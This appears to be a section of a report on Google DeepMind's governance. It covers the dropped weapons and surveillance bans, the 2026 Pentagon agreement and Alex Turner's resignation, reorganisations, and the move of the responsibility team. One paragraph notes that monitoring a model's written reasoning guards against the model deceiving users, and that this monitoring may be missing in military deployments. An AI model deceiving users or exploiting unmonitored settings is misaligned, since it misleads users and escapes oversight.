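The council's influence also depends on the rules it applies. Until February 2025, Google's AI Principles set out seven objectives, including social benefit, safety and privacy. They also listed four areas in which Google would not design or deploy AI. Three were weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. The fourth was technologies likely to cause overall harm, but Google could proceed with these if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

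On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, dated the same day, gave the company's firmest account of the council's authority, even as the new principles loosened the council's rules. Google later said it had updated the principles to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

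The revision shifted the burden of proof to the objector. Under the old principles, a council member who objected to a weapons project could point to the ban, and the project's supporters had to show that it did not apply. Afterwards, the objector had to argue that the likely harm was too great compared with the benefits, a judgement on which senior colleagues could easily disagree. The new approach allows for cases that a flat ban handles badly, such as a defensive system that would save many lives, but it gives the council less protection when a project is valuable to the company.

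DeepMind's own Operating Principles might have preserved a stricter standard. In June 2023 TNW reported that these principles still ruled out autonomous weapons. But by October the company was telling the British government that Google's AI Principles guided which projects it "will and will not pursue", and its later descriptions of the council mention only Google's principles. It is unclear whether anyone formally withdrew the Operating Principles.

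### Alex Turner and the Pentagon agreement

The military contract of April 2026, which covered classified work, was an early and difficult case for the revised standard. The Pentagon had been pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026), while Anthropic refused and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk".

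Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to prevent Google's agreement and then resigned. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) is the most detailed public account from inside the company. Turner gathered about 250 signatures from colleagues on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal with help from experts in military and surveillance law. The proposal would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence.

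Turner also proposed a new review body with seven seats, two of them for Google's cloud business. It could delay a contract by at most ten days and would advise the chief scientist and the chief executive in private. If they overrode it, a yearly report to all AI staff would have to disclose this. The design gave the body little power to forbid anything and relied on managers not wanting to explain themselves to their employees. None of the company's descriptions of the Responsibility and Safety Council includes a similar disclosure rule.

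Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy managers evaluate it. They did not reply at first, and their staff later told him that an answer would take months. News of the signed agreement broke on 27 April. Turner wrote that its ethical terms did not bind the military, because they were phrased only as what it "should not" do. He posted at the time that Google had affirmed it "can't veto usage".

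Hassabis defended the agreement to staff. By Turner's account, he insisted that the company's AI principles "haven't changed" and argued that it needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. He said the test was whether the benefits substantially outweighed the harms. Turner replied that a principle has to commit a company in advance, and that Google could have offered the military acceptable uses without offering every lawful one. Turner is right that the principles changed, since the text included the bans before February 2025 but not afterwards. Hassabis may have meant that the underlying values were the same, but employees could not hold Google to values it had removed from the text.

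Whether Google should have refused is less clear. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would still have supplied its models, but he hoped that a refusal by Google, added to Anthropic's, would have encouraged other companies to resist. He also raised a safety problem. Google's framework lists monitoring a model's written reasoning as a possible safeguard against the model deceiving its users. Turner expects Gemini to run in secure military data centres, cut off from Google, where by default nobody trained to monitor that reasoning would be doing so. If so, Google could approve a model partly because of a safeguard that one of its largest customers does not use. However, Turner was inferring the technical arrangement, and he hoped the military would develop its own monitoring.

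Turner's account is first-hand, but he wanted a particular outcome and could not see everything that executives did in private. Because the agreement lacked binding terms, he inferred that Dean never threatened to resign, which is reasonable but not certain. In August he added that Dean had since left Google, and that nothing public showed the agreement to be the reason. He also included evidence in Google's favor, crediting an ethics review with the company's decision to stop bidding for a drone contract. That decision is the closest thing to a public refusal, but Turner did not say that the Responsibility and Safety Council carried out the review.

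Other employees looked for influence outside the company's review process. About 20 directors and vice-presidents openly signed a staff letter against classified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Sofia Liguori, who was still at the company then, said managers had responded to concerns by encouraging staff to trust the leadership, and that "it's all left very broad". Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that UK staff voted in May to unionise over the contracts.

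No source shows that the council reviewed the Pentagon agreement. It may have done so confidentially, and the two policy managers who received Turner's proposal may have been members. The agreement may also have fallen outside the council's remit, which covers Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations, because the contract was Google's. In that case, the council could have examined Gemini thoroughly before its release but had no say in the terms of its military use.

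## The 2023 merger and the 2026 transfer to global affairs

The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed Google DeepMind's own work, so its reach depended partly on how separate the laboratory was from the rest of Google. DeepMind's founders had sought more separation for years, but their effort failed in 2021. Google later moved some of its other responsibility teams into the laboratory, and in 2026 it transferred the laboratory's own responsibility team to global affairs.

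### The end of the autonomy talks

In April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that negotiations with Google over a more independent structure had ended. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarised a Wall Street Journal report on the talks. DeepMind's leaders had suggested a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. The founders believed that no single corporation should control such a powerful technology. But neither proposal made financial sense for Google, which had paid for the company and was still covering its losses.

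Hassabis told staff on the same call that an ethics board, mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's research and its applications. Suleyman, who had moved to Google the year before, already sat on this board, and Ibrahim was about to join it, according to Fudzilla (2021). The board reviewed new projects and products for the company, so it was probably not the ethics board of 2014, which dealt with a more distant technology. DeepMind's internal review meetings continued alongside the board's reviews.

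The founders had asked for a separate legal structure, which might have let DeepMind refuse some of its owner's requests. Instead, Google's executives held a majority on the board that judged DeepMind's work. Its members included one current and one former DeepMind executive. It is unclear whether the members voted or could stop a project. Google was also planning to enlarge its own AI ethics team, which suggests that it wanted more scrutiny of the technology, but only from inside the company.

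### The merger with Google Brain

On 20 April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Brain, the AI team in its research division, to form Google DeepMind. In *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, set out who would run the combined laboratory. Hassabis became its chief executive. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and advising both Google DeepMind and what remained of Google Research. Google Research kept its work on responsible AI and now reported to James Manyika, the former fellow of DeepMind Ethics & Society. Google therefore still had at least two groups working on similar questions, one under Hassabis and the other under Manyika.

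Both executives wrote a good deal about responsibility in general. Pichai wrote that the new laboratory would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis (2023) used nearly the same words in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, and added that the work called for "greater speed" and simpler decision-making. He did not discuss what to do when speed and safety conflict, the situation a review council exists to handle.

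He announced only one new oversight body, a Scientific Board led by Koray Kavukcuoglu that would oversee the laboratory's research progress and direction. Hassabis, Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Zoubin Ghahramani of Brain and Shane Legg were to choose its members. The five included Legg, who was concerned with long-term risks, but not Ibrahim. Neither announcement mentioned DeepMind's ethics researchers, its responsible development team or its review council.

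That omission is weak evidence of neglect. Merger announcements rarely cover every team, and Hassabis acknowledged that staff would have "lots of questions" about where they stood. By October the company was describing the council to the British government as still operating. The council's new commercial setting was a more serious worry. Fortune's (2023) coverage of the merger cited a Bloomberg report that Google workers had complained the company was making compromises on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT. AlphaFold had been an easier case, but after the merger the laboratory's main job was to build models for Google's products, and a delay could lose the company customers.

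### The 2024 moves

A third Google group, the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), checked internal projects against the AI Principles. In 2022 Google put RESIN into the compliance unit of global affairs, the division where it would later send DeepMind's responsibility team. Google said the 2022 move would bring "more centralized governance" across its products. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, some RESIN members feared they would end up protecting Google more than preventing harm to consumers.

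Google then broke the team up. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly, and about 90 per cent of its staff moved to Trust and Safety, which was also within global affairs. Employees questioned whether Google could still meet its commitment to responsible AI. The break-up shows that being in global affairs had not given RESIN much security, but it does not prove that the fears of 2022 were correct, because a team can lose its leader and its separate identity in any division.

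In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move in the opposite direction, joining Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing. Those teams presumably included RESIN's staff. Pichai expected the two changes to make accountability clearer and improve the flow of information between models, products and users.

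The reasoning was sensible because developers make many of the decisions that affect a model's behaviour, such as what data to train it on, long before the product is finished. Researchers who work nearby can hear about those decisions early enough to influence them. The change also put more of Google's ethics work under Hassabis, alongside the DeepMind researchers who had continued the 2017 unit's work.

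Working close to the models gave staff little say over who used them. In the same memo, Pichai warned employees that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Nearly 200 Google DeepMind workers still signed a letter that year asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. TIME described a dispute between some workers in the lab and Google's cloud business, which sold services including DeepMind's AI to governments and militaries. The signatories thought the military sales broke Google's own AI rules, but the contracts belonged to the cloud business.

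### Hassabis becomes chair

The chain of command above the laboratory was also changing. In 2025 Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, a second post as Google's chief AI architect, to build the company's Gemini models into its products. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and reported to Pichai in the new role. Cai (2026) found in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that some London leaders had less influence over Gemini afterwards. By then Hassabis had handed much of Gemini's management to his deputies.

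Google made the shift official on 5 August 2026, when *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, with responsibilities including Gemini development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. The announcement did not mention the responsibility team. Dean left at the same time to start a company with a colleague, Sanjay Ghemawat.

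Hassabis, the laboratory's most senior advocate for thinking about AI's effects on society, kept the title of chair but gave up day-to-day control. A Google spokesperson said he would work on research and strategy related to the societal impacts of AGI and have few direct reports, Cai reported. A month later, the team that studied some of AI's effects on society was due to join a different division.

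Employees disagreed about how much the change mattered. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers thought losing a chief executive without a replacement meant losing some independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to California and said the laboratory would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

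There was also a commercial case for tighter control. Google had repeatedly delayed its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and engineers blamed the company for neglecting coding. Cai's sources added that disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left important areas short of resources. One person in charge could settle such disagreements faster. But heavy pressure to release the next model also makes it difficult for reviewers to recommend waiting. Hassabis had resisted some of Google's money-making efforts, and some staff worried that the laboratory would now have less protection from commercial demands.

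Staff had few formal ways to challenge any of this. After UK employees voted to unionise in May, Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. Nolan reported that the two sides were already arguing over which employees the union should represent, and that some workers feared American managers would be less accommodating.

### The responsibility team's transfer

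The first sign of the next move came on 6 August, when Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a meeting of the whole laboratory that day-to-day work would stay the same but that several nontechnical teams would leave DeepMind for Google's corporate structure. Cai's sources did not list the teams. The responsibility team may have been one of them, although "nontechnical" does not fit people who test advanced models for weapons risks very well.

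Three weeks later, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that the responsibility team would join global affairs. Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the change. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) and Blueprint for Free Speech both summarised the report. Google planned the transfer for early September as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

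Helen King led the team, which had about 90 members. They tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, broadly meaning whether a model could help someone make or use such weapons. They also studied chatbots' psychological effects on users. The weapons tests probably fed into decisions under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, so a change in the team's position within the company could affect those decisions as well as its research papers.

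Staff's main objections, which they raised with their managers, were that the move would weaken the independence of their research, since global affairs also runs Google's lobbying, and that it would reduce their access to the work of Gemini's developers. Blueprint for Free Speech reported that team members feared this loss of access would make it harder to ask the right research questions. DIGITIMES added that they were worried about being able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

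The worry about access is understandable because testers have a better idea of which dangerous tasks to test if they know what the developers have changed. The developers may, for instance, have trained a model on more biology or connected it to new tools. Anyone who can use the finished model can ask it for help with a dangerous task and record the answer, but knowledge of the changes often comes from conversations and shared documents rather than a formal handover. A tester in another division may therefore receive the model on time but learn too late why it behaves differently.

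Some members were worried enough to ask for transfers to research teams that were staying in DeepMind. Google refused, possibly because the team would have been worse at its job if it had lost its most experienced people during the move to global affairs. But the refusals removed the simplest way to keep some of those people close to the developers. Members who disagreed with the plan had to accept it or leave, at a time when rival laboratories were recruiting heavily from DeepMind.

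Google denied that the change would harm its safety work. It said in a statement that many teams across the company worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would help them better inform the safety of its models and products. Google thus answered the charge that it was downgrading the work, but it did not directly address the staff's worry about seeing less of Gemini's development.

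Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, a short news summary, gives a more specific assurance that the team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources, and that other safety teams, covering model behaviour, privacy and security, would remain in the laboratory. These details need some caution because the fuller accounts do not include them. If they are correct, Google DeepMind would still have its own safety specialists, and the team could still run large tests, although computing access would not give it a place in the developers' discussions.

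### Two opposite reasons for moving

In 2024 Google argued that responsible AI researchers should work near the people who build models, but in 2026 it argued that responsibility teams should work near one another. Google had already used a similar argument when it put RESIN into global affairs and gathered other teams in Trust and Safety. The 2026 policy was therefore less of a reversal for Google as a whole than for Google DeepMind.

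For this team, though, the earlier argument seems stronger. Testing for weapons risks depends on knowing the models well, and by 2026 those models were changing quickly. Google did not explain in its statement why closeness to the model builders had become less important. Some of the people who came from Google Research in 2024 may have been among the 90. If so, Google moved them next to the builders and then away again in under two and a half years.

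Independence is a harder question, because the team needed to be independent of more than one group. After 5 August, its chain of command inside Google DeepMind ended with Kavukcuoglu, who was also responsible for finishing Gemini. Evaluators who answer to the person in charge of a product have an obvious reason to judge it leniently. A separate division could in principle protect them from that pressure.

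Global affairs is an awkward choice for that purpose. Its employees have to persuade governments that Google can be trusted with AI, and a finding that a Gemini model gives dangerous help with biology would make their job harder, so its managers might prefer such a finding to be worded mildly or published late. There is no evidence that they have interfered with the team's results. The staff's concern was about incentives and closely resembled the one that RESIN's members had raised in 2022.

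A better test of the transfer would be whether the team can still see a model early, report an unwelcome result to someone who can stop the release, and publish its research. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, published about a month after the planned date of the move, still covered independent testing for weapons risks. But outside evaluators did that testing, so it is weak evidence of what Google's own team could see, and much of the work on that model probably took place before September.

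If King remained the council's co-chair after the transfer, one of the two people leading the laboratory's reviews would belong to the division that handles Google's lobbying. That might give the council more direct access to Google's senior management, including on contracts that the laboratory does not control. But the laboratory would no longer run its internal reviews entirely by itself.
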